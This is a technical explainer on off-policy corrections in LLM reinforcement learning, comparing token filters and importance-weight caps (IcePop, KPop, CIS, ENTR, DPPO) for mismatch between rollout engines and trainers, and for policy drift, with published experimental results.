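The bracket is $k^2$ expanded using the identity. On the trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million. The factor $(1-p)^2$ reduces the last term to 22.9, which is still nearly all of the average squared weight. A single token with a weight of about 3,400 could produce an average of 22.9 over the 511,000 tokens in this sample, so another sample might give a very different number. Because one token can dominate the average, the weights need some limit, and the choice of limit determines which tokens lose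 influence.

### What rare tokens contribute to learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model has sampled, and an unfamiliar line of reasoning often starts with an unlikely token. If a filter mostly removes unlikely tokens, the model learns less from the unfamiliar reasoning it samples. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that limits on the ratio in general over-penalise rare tokens, which are often exploratory, and under-penalise likely ones.

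Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and found that it learned substantially faster when they switched off PPO's clip for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. In the unmodified run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15, and they often came from positions where the model spread its probability over many tokens. Switching off only the upper limit preserved the variety of the model's output but hardly sped up learning. Switching off only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then the output lost its variety and the reward dropped. Learning was both fast and stable only when both limits were off. The clip's limits were 0.8 and 1.28, a much narrower range than IcePop's band, so the result is only indirect evidence about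 filters on the mismatch ratio.

A selection effect described in *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is also a reason to distrust rare tokens. Because the rollout engine chooses the tokens, it tends to choose those whose probability it has overestimated. This makes little difference for a likely token, but the paper derives that a rare token's rollout probability will typically be above the trainer's, which pushes $k$ below 1. The proposed remedy is to exclude from both sampling and training every token whose probability is less than about two millionths of the most likely token's. In the paper's test on a 14-billion-parameter model, this kept the gap between the engines stable, while training without any correction collapsed early. The derivation assumes small, independent errors in the logits, which describes a dense model better than a mixture-of-experts model with gaps above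 10.

A rare token with an extreme ratio may be useful exploration or an artefact of the rollout engine, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

A ratio band can keep high-probability tokens even when their probability has changed a lot. Qi, Zhou and colleagues compare a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 with one that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The falling token's ratio is 0.81, inside PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens. The rising token's ratio is 100, far outside those limits, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. IcePop's band is looser than PPO's and would keep a token that fell from 0.99 to 0.50.

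### Four other tests

Four published rules replace the fixed limit on the ratio. KPop uses a divergence between the two probabilities, and calibrated importance sampling (CIS) uses the difference in their log-odds. The Entropy-Normalized Trust Region (ENTR) uses the ratio relative to the model's uncertainty, and Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) uses the difference in probability. The following table applies each rule to the three tokens.

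| Rule | Quantity and limit | Rare | Middling | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcePop | $k$, 0.5 to 5 | 7.3, dropped | 4.2, kept | 1.06, kept |
| KPop | Binary KL, 2 | 0.011, kept | 0.43, kept | 0.077, kept |
| CIS | $e^{\varepsilon}$, 3.3 | 7.4, capped | 7.4, capped | 7.4, capped |
| ENTR | $(\log k)^2$ / entropy, 1.6 | 380, dropped | 5.6, dropped | 0.015, kept |
| DPPO | Probability difference, 0.2 | 0.009, kept | 0.38, dropped | 0.06, kept |

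The ENTR row applies if the rollout engine put all the remaining probability on one other token, and the DPPO row applies if the answer was correct. The DPPO limit is an illustrative value, while the other limits come from published experiments. ENTR and DPPO use the total ratio, which equals $k$ here because the weights have not changed since sampling.

Every rule gives a different result, and the differences follow from what each one treats as a large disagreement.

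### KPop: a divergence between two coins

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), who include developers of IcePop, proposed KPop after seeing the gap between the engines widen during IcePop training. They treat the choice of the next token as a coin toss with two outcomes, the sampled token or anything else, and compute the KL divergence between the two engines' coins:

$$\mathrm{KL}_B(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

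KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so KPop computes it both ways and keeps a token if the larger value is at most a limit $\phi$:

$$\max\left(\mathrm{KL}_B(p\,\|\,q),\ \mathrm{KL}_B(q\,\|\,p)\right) \le \phi$$

The log-ratio in the first term is multiplied by $p$, so a large ratio between two tiny probabilities adds little. The rare token's value is 0.011, far below the usual limit of 2.

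That limit is extremely permissive for some tokens. At a trainer probability of 0.5, a token's ratio is too high only when it exceeds 100, which requires a rollout probability below about 0.005. At a trainer probability of 0.99, KPop is stricter than IcePop. It drops the token when the rollout probability is below about 0.42, whereas IcePop's upper bound removes it only below about 0.20.

KPop also lets through the large importance weights that made a limit necessary. In the version Yu and colleagues tested, a token that passes keeps its full weight $k$. A token with a rollout probability of 0.001 and a trainer probability of 0.05 has a divergence of 0.15, so it passes with a weight of 50. This probably explains why the largest gradient in their KPop runs averaged 29, compared with 2.8 for IcePop and 70 for the exact correction.

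In single precision, both engines' probabilities for a token can round to 1, which makes the formula produce the undefined expression $0 \cdot \log(0/0)$. The original code in the training library AReaL counted such tokens as failing the test. Yu and colleagues found that this version rejected 22% of tokens, including many on which the engines agreed perfectly. When they recomputed the test in double precision, it rejected 0.45%. A proposed addition to verl, by yan-sun-x, in *[rollout, algo] feat*, avoids the problem by keeping both probabilities at least one millionth away from 0 and 1. It uses $\phi = 2$ as its preset and applies the test through verl's `rollout_rs` setting. Users still have to choose $\phi$, and the effect of a given value is hard to judge by eye because the range of ratios it accepts changes so much with $p$.

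### Calibrated importance sampling: a cap that depends on confidence

Yu and colleagues place the limit directly on the log-odds. Since errors there have a similar spread at most probabilities, they cap $e^{\varepsilon}$ at a single value $1+\lambda$ for every token. Substituting the cap into the identity gives $p + (1-p)(1+\lambda) = 1 + \lambda(1-p)$, so the importance weight becomes

$$\min\left(k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\right)$$

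With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, CIS gives the rare token a weight of 3.28 instead of 7.3, the middling token 2.15 instead of 4.2, and the confident token 1.023 instead of 1.064. It removes no tokens, and it leaves weights below 1 unchanged because they add almost nothing to the variance.

For a nearly certain token the cap can be so close to 1 that it falls below the precision of the stored log-probabilities. The rule would then be correcting rounding in the storage format. CIS avoids this with a floor $\kappa = 0.005$ on the factor $1-p$. The full procedure for each token is short:

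1. Take the exponential of the difference between the trainer's and the rollout engine's log-probabilities to get $k$.
2. Compute $1-p$ from the trainer's probability, and replace it with $\kappa$ if it is smaller.
3. Multiply the result by $\lambda$ and add 1 to get the cap.
4. Use the smaller of $k$ and the cap as the weight, and treat it as a constant in the gradient.

To compare the rules, Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems, for 87 updates. They averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs per rule.

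| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncation at 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| KPop, limit 2 | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| CIS | **34.78** | **37.16** | **69.88** |

CIS has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop is only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the standard deviation between runs is often more than half a point. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the lead also depends on $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues tried six other positive values there and got averages from 32.53 to 34.08, all below IcePop's 34.18. They chose $\lambda$ on that model from three values fixed in advance, while IcePop and the other rules ran with default settings. But they kept the same $\lambda$ for the other two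 models, and CIS also came first on those.

IcePop beat truncation on two of the three models in the table, even though it removes rare tokens and truncation keeps them at a reduced weight. This is some evidence against the view that losing rare tokens is harmful. However, over-rejection may matter less in short runs like these, or the benefit of removing extreme tokens may outweigh the harm of losing rare ones.

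Yu and colleagues find that where a cap is placed matters. They grouped sampled tokens by trainer probability and measured the average weight each cap removes. Below a probability of 0.3, CIS removes less than half as much as truncation at 2. Above about 0.57, CIS has the tighter cap and removes more. Of the tokens that CIS caps during training, 83% have a trainer probability of at least 0.9, compared with 25% for truncation. But CIS removes very little weight from each of these tokens, and more than half of the weight it removes comes from tokens below 0.9.

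They also estimated the resulting bias in the gradient, the difference between its average with the cap and its average under the exact correction. The bias was 0.0064 for CIS and 0.0078 for truncation, a modest difference, and they calculated it with gradients of the logits rather than of all the model's weights. The contrast was larger in a training experiment, where lowering the truncation cap to 1.13 affected 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% for CIS, but average accuracy fell to 8.88. Accuracy varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.24.

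Raising small weights did even more harm. Yu and colleagues added a lower limit of $(1+p)/2$ to the CIS weight, which corresponds to $e^{\varepsilon} \ge 1/2$ and gives every token a weight of at least one half. Average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 6.01, far below the untrained model. Truncation code that also raises small weights, as XTuner's does, may therefore be risky. It is less clear why the damage was so severe, because the run with no correction did not use these weights and still improved on the untrained model. But that run skipped the trainer's separate scoring pass, so PPO's clip probably acted on its total ratio and limited some of the same tokens.

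CIS has two parameters to set, the floor and $\lambda$. The floor depends on the precision of the stored log-probabilities. Average accuracy fell to 29.02 without a floor and to 32.17 with a floor of 0.1. Yu and colleagues expect that $\lambda$ may need retuning for other engines or number formats. They expect any of these corrections to matter less for dense models, but they didn't train any.

### ENTR: a limit that widens when the model is undecided

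A token can be rare because the model had many plausible continuations, or because it strongly preferred another one. IcePop, KPop and CIS see only the probability of the sampled token, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, use the entropy of the rollout engine's whole distribution, a measure of how undecided it was:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

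Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it equals $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. With $\delta$ for the logarithm of the total ratio, ENTR keeps a token if

$$\frac{\delta^2}{H + \epsilon} \le \tau$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The accepted range of $\delta$ is therefore roughly $\pm\sqrt{\tau H}$.

The division by entropy $H$ is meant to account for the fact that a change in the logits can alter the probabilities more when the model is undecided. If the changes in the logits span a range of at most $R$, the average of $\delta^2$ over tokens drawn from the rollout engine is at most $R(e^R-1)H$, so dividing by $H$ removes the bound's dependence on entropy. The bound limits only the average, however, and a rare token drawn where the model was confident can lie far outside it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues regard such tokens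 as noise, because a small absolute error divided by a tiny probability gives a very large ratio.

If the rollout engine had put nearly all its probability on one alternative to the rare token, the entropy would be about 0.01 and the rare token's score about 380, far above the limit of 1.6. With the same ratio, the rare token would pass at an entropy above about 2.5, the entropy of a choice between twelve equally likely tokens. The confident token passes in either case. ENTR thus removes rare tokens sampled at confident positions but does not address disagreements about the confident token itself.

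An ablation on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions that an agent answers by searching documents, measures the two effects separately. With a 30-billion-parameter model, fixed-threshold masking reached 32.53% accuracy. Keeping the high-entropy tokens that the fixed threshold would drop added 2.55 points, and removing the low-entropy tokens that it would keep added 2.20. Doing both added 4.81. This is better evidence than the CIS comparison that a fixed threshold both removes tokens it should keep and keeps tokens it should remove, although it comes from one task.

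In a second experiment, Zhao, Xie and colleagues set every rule to reject 0.07% of tokens at the start of training on GSM8K with tool use, then kept the limits fixed. This experiment also included M2PO, which drops the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios in a batch until the average of the rest meets a target.

| Rule | Final rejected share | Average entropy where tokens were rejected | Accuracy |
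|---|---|---|---|
| IcePop | 19.16% | 3.47 | 65.3% |
| KPop | 17.35% | 2.93 | 70.5% |
| M2PO | 0.24% | 1.89 | 94.4% |
| ENTR | 0.12% | 0.11 | 95.7% |

ENTR rejected tokens where the model was confident and IcePop rejected tokens where it was undecided, as expected from the formulas. The accuracy gap is harder to interpret because the IcePop and KPop runs became unstable, and collapse alone may make ratios more extreme and raise entropy. M2PO came within 1.3 points of ENTR without using entropy.

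These runs were also asynchronous, with data up to 18 versions old in the GSM8K case, so the ratios included a good deal of policy drift. Zhao, Xie and colleagues suggest that the large ratios at high-entropy positions reflect exploration, because entropy and ratio jump together when the rollout engine receives new weights partway through a response. The same jump could also occur if entropy rises briefly because the updated model is continuing text it was unlikely to generate.

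The rollout engine has to record the entropy at each position while sampling, which adds no forward pass. The limit $\tau$ is still set separately for each task, at 1.0 for BrowseComp-Plus and 1.6 elsewhere. Varying $\tau$ between 0.7 and 1.6 changed accuracy by 1.4 points on BrowseComp-Plus and by up to 2 points on competition mathematics.

### DPPO: a limit on the probability that moves

Qi, Zhou and colleagues start from the theory behind PPO, which guarantees improvement as long as the new policy's distribution stays close to the one that produced the data. A common measure of that distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary. It also equals half the average of $|r-1|$ over sampled tokens, where $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the sampling probability. PPO's clip can therefore be read as a single-sample estimate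 of this distance, which is very noisy when the vocabulary contains many rare tokens.

DPPO replaces that estimate. In its simplest form it compares the current trainer probability $\pi$ with the rollout probability $\mu$ and sets the token's factor to

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A\,(\pi-\mu) > 0 \text{ and } |\pi-\mu| > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the limit on the difference, and $\hat A$ is the advantage. The first condition is one-sided, like PPO's clip, but it measures the difference from the rollout probability. With $\delta = 0.2$, the middling token loses its gradient if the answer was correct but keeps it if the answer was wrong, because lowering the token's probability would bring it back towards the rollout value.

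*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) writes the same limit as a band on the ratio, $1 \pm \delta/\mu$, which makes it easy to compare with IcePop. The upper bound is about 148 for the rare token and 2.7 for the middling one. The confident token has a rollout probability of 0.93, so its ratio cannot reach its upper bound of 1.21.

To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. Training collapsed without a mask. They then blocked only tokens from wrong answers whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the rollout value. This kept training stable while affecting no more than 0.5% of updates, but blocking only falls of at least 0.8 did not. The result supports the concern about large shifts on likely tokens, since only a token with a rollout probability above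 0.5 can fall that far. However, a ratio band could also catch these tokens. A fall of 0.5 at least halves the probability, so a lower bound of 0.5 on the same ratio would catch all of them, along with many rare tokens whose probabilities barely moved.

In larger runs on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with a raised upper clip. Like KPop, DPPO does not cap the weights of the tokens it keeps. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that capping the weights made their unstable baselines collapse sooner, and they suspect that the cap suppressed rare tokens. Yu and colleagues, however, found that truncation worked better than the exact ratio on two of three models.

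DPPO users must choose $\delta$ and a measure of distance. Total variation and KL divergence both worked, and tracking the 20 most likely tokens was little better than comparing the sampled token with all the others. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for applying the same $\delta$ at every position in a response. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions the other half of the rule, which uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update increases the distance. An update to one token also changes the probabilities of all the others, so the overall distance can shrink even when the sampled token's ratio moves further from 1.

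## Numerical disagreement and policy drift: which one the filter catches

A ratio filter can remove a token because the two engines disagree about it, because the weights have changed since it was sampled, or both. The reason depends on which two probabilities the software divides. The table shows how a filter that keeps ratios from 0.5 to 2 treats two tokens.

| | Token F | Token G |
|---|---|---|
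| Rollout probability when sampled | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Trainer probability, same weights | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trainer probability, current weights | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Mismatch ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Update ratio | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total ratio | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Filter on the mismatch ratio | dropped | kept |
| Filter on the total ratio | kept | dropped |

The engines disagree threefold on token F, but a filter on the total ratio keeps it because later updates have halved its probability, bringing the ratio back inside the band. The engines agree exactly on token G, and the filter drops it only because the model has become more likely to produce it. Dropping G matters little if the answer was right, because PPO's clip would have stopped the gradient anyway, but if the answer was wrong, it removes a gradient that would have lowered G's probability again.

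A filter meant only to limit variance should keep token F, because the token's exact importance weight for the current model is 1.5, which adds little variance. But a developer who treats a threefold disagreement as a sign of error will want to drop the token, and can't detect that disagreement from the total ratio.

*QaRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with low-precision rollouts, treats the correction for engine mismatch and PPO's update ratio as conceptually separate. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* argues that one threshold cannot work for both. Numerical errors need a strict band on both sides of 1, but an equally strict band on policy changes would slow learning.

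Even when the ratios are separated, the mismatch ratio compares the engines only at the old weights. The rollout engine's probability for token F under the current weights could be close to the trainer's 0.15 or far from it, and measuring it would require running the engine again.

### Recomputing the old probabilities or skipping the step

Recomputing the old probabilities gives all three ratios, as long as the trainer still has the weights that generated the text. Bypass gives only the total ratio.

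At the first update on a fresh batch, the choice does not affect the filter, because the total ratio still equals the mismatch ratio. Each further update adds drift. Token G would pass the filter at the first update and fail at a later one, even though the engines had not changed.

Asynchronous training adds a third case, because the trainer may have moved on before the response arrives.

| How the trainer gets the old probability | Ratio to the rollout probability contains | Ratio that PPO clips contains |
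|---|---|---|
| Recomputes it with the sampling weights | Mismatch | All drift |
| Recomputes it with newer weights | Mismatch and earlier drift | Later drift |
| Uses the rollout value (bypass) | Mismatch and all drift | Mismatch and all drift |

In the middle row, a band chosen for synchronous training will tend to reject more tokens as the trainer runs further ahead, even if the engines agree as well as before. The share of tokens rejected in such a system therefore reflects policy drift as well as numerical error.

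Recomputing the old probabilities with newer weights also weakens PPO's clip. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the rollout engine for a 0.6-billion-parameter model kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps. Their PPO runs recomputed the old probabilities before each batch, so the clip limited how far the policy moved within a batch but not how far it drifted from the weights used to generate the text. Accuracy on arithmetic puzzles fell from 8.2% to 0, whereas training on fresh samples raised it to 46.5%. A method that clipped against the sampling weights reached 31.7%. That method also corrected for numerical disagreement and made one update per batch instead of four, so clipping against the sampling weights may not account for the whole difference.

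The recomputed value can also be noisy. Ma and colleagues ran the same text through a mixture-of-experts model twice in Megatron and got different probabilities, with an estimated KL divergence of 0.00084 between passes. That is more than half of the 0.0015 they measured between Megatron and SGLang. Some of the difference a filter measures between engines may therefore be variation within the trainer. The amount of noise depends on the software, since the scoring program that Yu and colleagues used returned identical values each time.

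### Recovering a probability that the trainer no longer has

*Missing Old Logits* describes three ways to get the exact old probability in asynchronous training. The system can save earlier weights and reload the version that generated each token. It can run a separate copy of the model that computes old probabilities while the main one trains. Or it can interrupt generation before every weight update, score the unfinished responses with the weights it is about to replace, and then resume.

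Each has a drawback. Saving earlier weights took 40 GB of main memory and 25 extra seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 76 GB and 150 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The separate copy shortened or lengthened this stage of training by 7%, depending on how the hardware was divided. Interrupting generation needs no stored weights but leaves the rollout engine idle while the trainer catches up.

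A substitute that takes less compute is to interpolate between the recorded rollout probability and the current trainer probability, but this adds no information about the engines. If the substitute lies halfway between the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, its ratio to the rollout probability is the square root of the total ratio. A band from 0.5 to 2 on that square root is the same as a band from 0.25 to 4 on the total ratio, and tokens F and G both pass.

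*Missing Old Logits* proposes using a running average of recent weights as the reference instead. The average should stay near the middle of the range of versions that produced the data. If it lags so far that fewer than 90% of tokens pass both the mask and the clip, the trainer resets it to the current weights. The table gives the mean success rate over five groups of agent tasks, such as customer service for an airline, with data at most three versions old.

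| Source of the old probability | 4B dense model | 30B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Newer weights that the trainer had available | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Interpolation | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Running average of weights | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Saved weights (exact) | 44.2 | 47.8 |

Using exact old probabilities added about five points on both models, which is fairly good evidence that separating the ratios cleanly helps. On the larger model, however, more than half of the average gain came from one group of tasks, which rose from 18.3 to 34.6. Interpolation did little better than using the newer weights, as one would expect from the algebra.

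Using exact old probabilities, the same project also varied the two limits on the 4-billion-parameter model. A looser limit on the mismatch ratio kept more tokens and sped up early learning but made later training less stable. The limits also affected each other, since both filters act on the same model even when exact probabilities separate what the two ratios measure. When the limit on policy change was looser, fewer tokens passed both filters early in training, even though the mismatch limit was unchanged.

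### An engine that matches the trainer bit for bit

Most training runs contain both numerical mismatch and policy drift, along with clipping that may mask either. Measuring the harm from numerical mismatch alone requires removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. Zhong and colleagues did this in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* by building VeXact, a rollout engine whose token probabilities match the FSDP trainer's bit for bit.

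VeXact removes the two causes of disagreement separately. It uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer, so there are no differences in implementation. Its kernels are also *batch-invariant*, meaning they divide up each calculation and add the parts in a fixed order regardless of how many requests the engine is processing. For attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens, the developers turned off a common speed-up that splits the stored context into pieces, because splitting it would change the order of addition.

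Zhong and colleagues first compared VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which makes one update per batch and has no clip. The samples were always fresh, so there was no policy drift. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

| | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after it | VeXact |
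|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 reward | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then deteriorated, while the VeXact run kept improving. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same contrast in stability. Because only the engine differed, this is strong evidence that numerical mismatch can ruin a run even without stale data. Neither run used a correction, so the comparison shows the size of the problem but doesn't test any particular filter.

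The next experiments used GRPO with four updates per batch on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. Training with VeXact was also more stable on a second training set, on a small Llama model, and with two other random seeds.

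These results make Li's advice in verl's documentation look optimistic. Li recommends bypass without further correction when both engines hold the same checkpoint and differ only slightly. The vLLM runs nearly met these conditions, with a small average disagreement per token in every batch, but they still degraded over hundreds of steps.

### Why recomputation and bypass both fail

Recomputing the old probabilities makes the mismatch between the rollout engine and the trainer hard to notice. Operators usually monitor the divergence between the current policy and the old one, and with recomputation the probabilities for both come from the trainer. In the vLLM run, two standard estimates of this divergence stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. With bypass, the estimates rose visibly because they used old probabilities from the rollout engine. An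 operator who recomputes old probabilities therefore also needs to log the mismatch ratio.

To look for the damage in the updates themselves, Zhong and colleagues computed a shifted version of the PPO loss for each unclipped token:

$$C(r) = -(r-1)A$$

The loss $(1 - r)A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $r$ is the current trainer probability divided by an old one, has the same gradient as the usual loss $-rA$. It is zero when $r = 1$, which makes small departures from 1 easier to see. It was calculated for the same tokens with each engine's old probability as the denominator.

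With VeXact the two versions were identical. With vLLM, the version based on the rollout probability stayed near zero, while the version based on the recomputed probability split by the sign of the advantage. The shift was positive and larger for tokens from worse-than-average answers. $A$ is negative for these tokens, so a positive $C$ means $r$ is above 1. Since the gradient is also proportional to $r$, recomputation gave these tokens somewhat too much weight. Random noise would not produce this skew, and a small skew can add up over hundreds of updates. The link to the later collapse is plausible but indirect, because the measurement covers the loss, not the direction of the full gradient.

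Bypass uses the correct denominator but has a different weakness. The gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model, while the text comes from the rollout engine's. A weight change that raises a token's probability in one program may not raise it in the other. Zhong and colleagues tested this by recalculating the probabilities of already sampled tokens after each model update. Some tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, becoming less likely after a good answer or more likely after a bad one. Over the first ten steps of training on school mathematics problems, this happened to 17.3% of tokens, compared with none when using VeXact.

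The 17.3% fits the explanation, but the zero for VeXact is surprising. All tokens share the same weights, so an update that favours many tokens should push a few others the wrong way even with perfect arithmetic. The count also treats tiny and large changes equally, so it is better evidence that updates transfer imperfectly between the engines than of how much learning is lost.

Qi and colleagues call the same weakness a *deployment gap*, because the weights that are best for the trainer may not be best for the engine that people will use. Importance weights and filters correct the gradient towards the trainer's objective, so even a perfect correction would leave this gap. In their tests, the only correction that avoided collapse in BF16 reached 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for training in FP16. That correction also slowed learning, so the deployment gap may not explain the whole five-point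 difference.

### Which ratio works better in a filter

Zhong and colleagues used VeXact as a reference to test how close each correction comes to a run with no mismatch. They used whole-response rejection, in which the trainer computes a disagreement score for each response and drops all of its tokens if the score is too high. One version computed the score from the mismatch ratio and another from the total ratio, with the rest of the loss kept the same.

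Rejection based on the mismatch ratio gave a higher reward than rejection based on the total ratio. Zhong and colleagues explain that the mismatch ratio measures how close the trainer's starting distribution is to the one that produced the text, while PPO's clip already limits how far the policy moves afterwards. A filter on the total ratio partly duplicates the clip. It also becomes stricter with each update on a batch, and can reject a response because the model has learned from it.

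The run that came closest to VeXact combined rejection on the mismatch ratio with truncation of token weights at 2. Zhong and colleagues found that the choice between two common scores for the response made little difference. They conclude that some errors affect single tokens and others build up over a whole response, so a filter at only one level misses some of them.

Some of the combination's gain could come from handling the mismatch separately from the policy update, rather than from the cap. The versions without a cap used the rollout probability as PPO's denominator, so the clip acted on the total ratio. The combined version used a recomputed old probability instead, so the clip acted only on the update ratio and the capped weight handled the mismatch. A run with this same denominator and uncapped weights would have helped separate the two effects.

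These runs support IcePop's choice of the mismatch ratio, but they don't show whether masking individual tokens works, because they dropped whole responses and capped token weights instead. The comparison also covers only mathematics, a small dense model and synchronous training.

### What is left to filter when the engines agree

A filter on the mismatch ratio removes nothing if every ratio is 1. Several remedies bring the ratios close to 1 by reducing the disagreement itself, and their results help check how much the filters contribute.

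Qi and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 by generating responses with a 1.5-billion-parameter dense model and scoring them in a separate trainer. The mismatch between generator and trainer over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

They then trained the same model on 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in a second library before it collapsed. Truncating token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent collapse. In FP16, the differences between GRPO, truncation, whole-response masking and the other algorithms almost disappeared, and the best runs came close to 100%. The corrections hardly mattered once the arithmetic was more precise, so most of their benefit in BF16 probably came from limiting the damage caused by numerical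 error.

FP16 trades range for precision. Its largest representable number is about 66,000, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16, and very small gradients can round to zero in FP16. The standard remedy is *loss scaling*, in which the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. In distributed training, all processors must check together that nothing has overflowed before the update. Qi and colleagues expect extremely large models to need extra engineering for this reason.

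Occasional numerical spikes also appeared in verl under FP16, so a filter could still be useful as a safeguard that rarely rejects tokens. Another option, running the rollout engine in 32-bit precision while training in BF16, was fully stable but made generation nearly three times slower.

Ma and colleagues use routing replay, which makes the trainer of a mixture-of-experts model reuse the rollout engine's choice of experts. The trainer still calculates each selected expert's weight from its own router scores, so the router continues to learn.

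Replay reduced the share of tokens with large probability ratios about tenfold. Ma and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model for up to 180 steps with one update per batch, starting from either the base model or a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the best average score over four mathematics benchmarks.

| | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 |
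| With truncation | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2 |
| With replay | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| With both | 70.1 | 69.2 |

Truncation helped when the engines chose different experts. Once replay had aligned them, adding truncation lowered the best score by about 1.6 points. Each setting was run only once, so a gap that small could be chance, but there is no evidence in the results that truncation is still needed. Ma and colleagues did not test replay together with a token mask.

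Replay adds modest overhead because the system has to store and transmit the routing choices, but Ma and colleagues report no loss of training speed. In tasks with several turns, the engine can keep the choices with its stored context, so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Replay cannot remove rounding differences within the experts or in the other layers, and it doesn't help with dense models.

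**Batch-invariant kernels** are the only approach that removes the numerical mismatch completely, and they do so only if both engines use the same kernels. If each engine has its own, each gives repeatable results, but the two sets of results can still differ. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, object that such kernels take extensive engineering and use graphics processors less efficiently. VeXact recovers some speed through other optimisations, and Zhong and colleagues cite newer kernels as evidence that the slowdown can shrink. For now, they present VeXact mainly as a tool for diagnosis and for tuning the thresholds of other corrections.

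The trainer and rollout engine can also match more closely when both use the same low precision. LMSYS compared a BF16 trainer with an 8-bit one, using an 8-bit rollout engine in both cases. On mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, the 8-bit trainer reduced the log-probability gap and the share of tokens whose importance weights hit the truncation cap.

In a further test on a 4-billion-parameter dense model, the developers kept the trainer's arithmetic in BF16 but rounded its weights and intermediate values to 8 bits and back during the forward pass. That alone lowered the truncated share to about the level of full 8-bit training, which indicates that rounding caused most of the extra disagreement and the difference in multiplication routines caused little of it. However, rounding to 8 bits makes the trainer less accurate, and with small batches 8-bit training can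 be slower than BF16.

Developers can combine these measures. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which training and inference share one engine and one copy of the weights. The system replays the routing choices and computes the final logits in 32-bit precision. A small gap remains because training and inference still use different kernels. Some of the data are also stale because the system starts new responses while training continues, but its developers applied no off-policy constraint in their run.

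### Drift remains

Data can be stale even when the sampler and trainer use identical engines. If the old probabilities come from the weights that sampled the data, a filter on the mismatch ratio will reject nothing, however old the data are. If the trainer recomputes those probabilities with newer weights, the filter will reject tokens, but only because of policy drift.

To distinguish numerical disagreement from policy drift, a system has to record which version of the policy generated each token. The asynchronous setup in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* stores a version number with every token's log-probability, and that number would also identify which saved weights to reload.

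Li and colleagues measured how quickly drift overtakes numerical error. An 8-bit rollout engine with up-to-date weights differed from the trainer by about 0.02 in log-probability per token throughout training. In a BF16 engine that kept its initial weights, the numerical part of the difference was below 0.001, but the drift grew a hundredfold over 40 steps. Training with capped importance weights worked well with the 8-bit engine, reaching a final accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 46.5% for training on fresh BF16 samples. With the stale engine, it reached only 20.9%.

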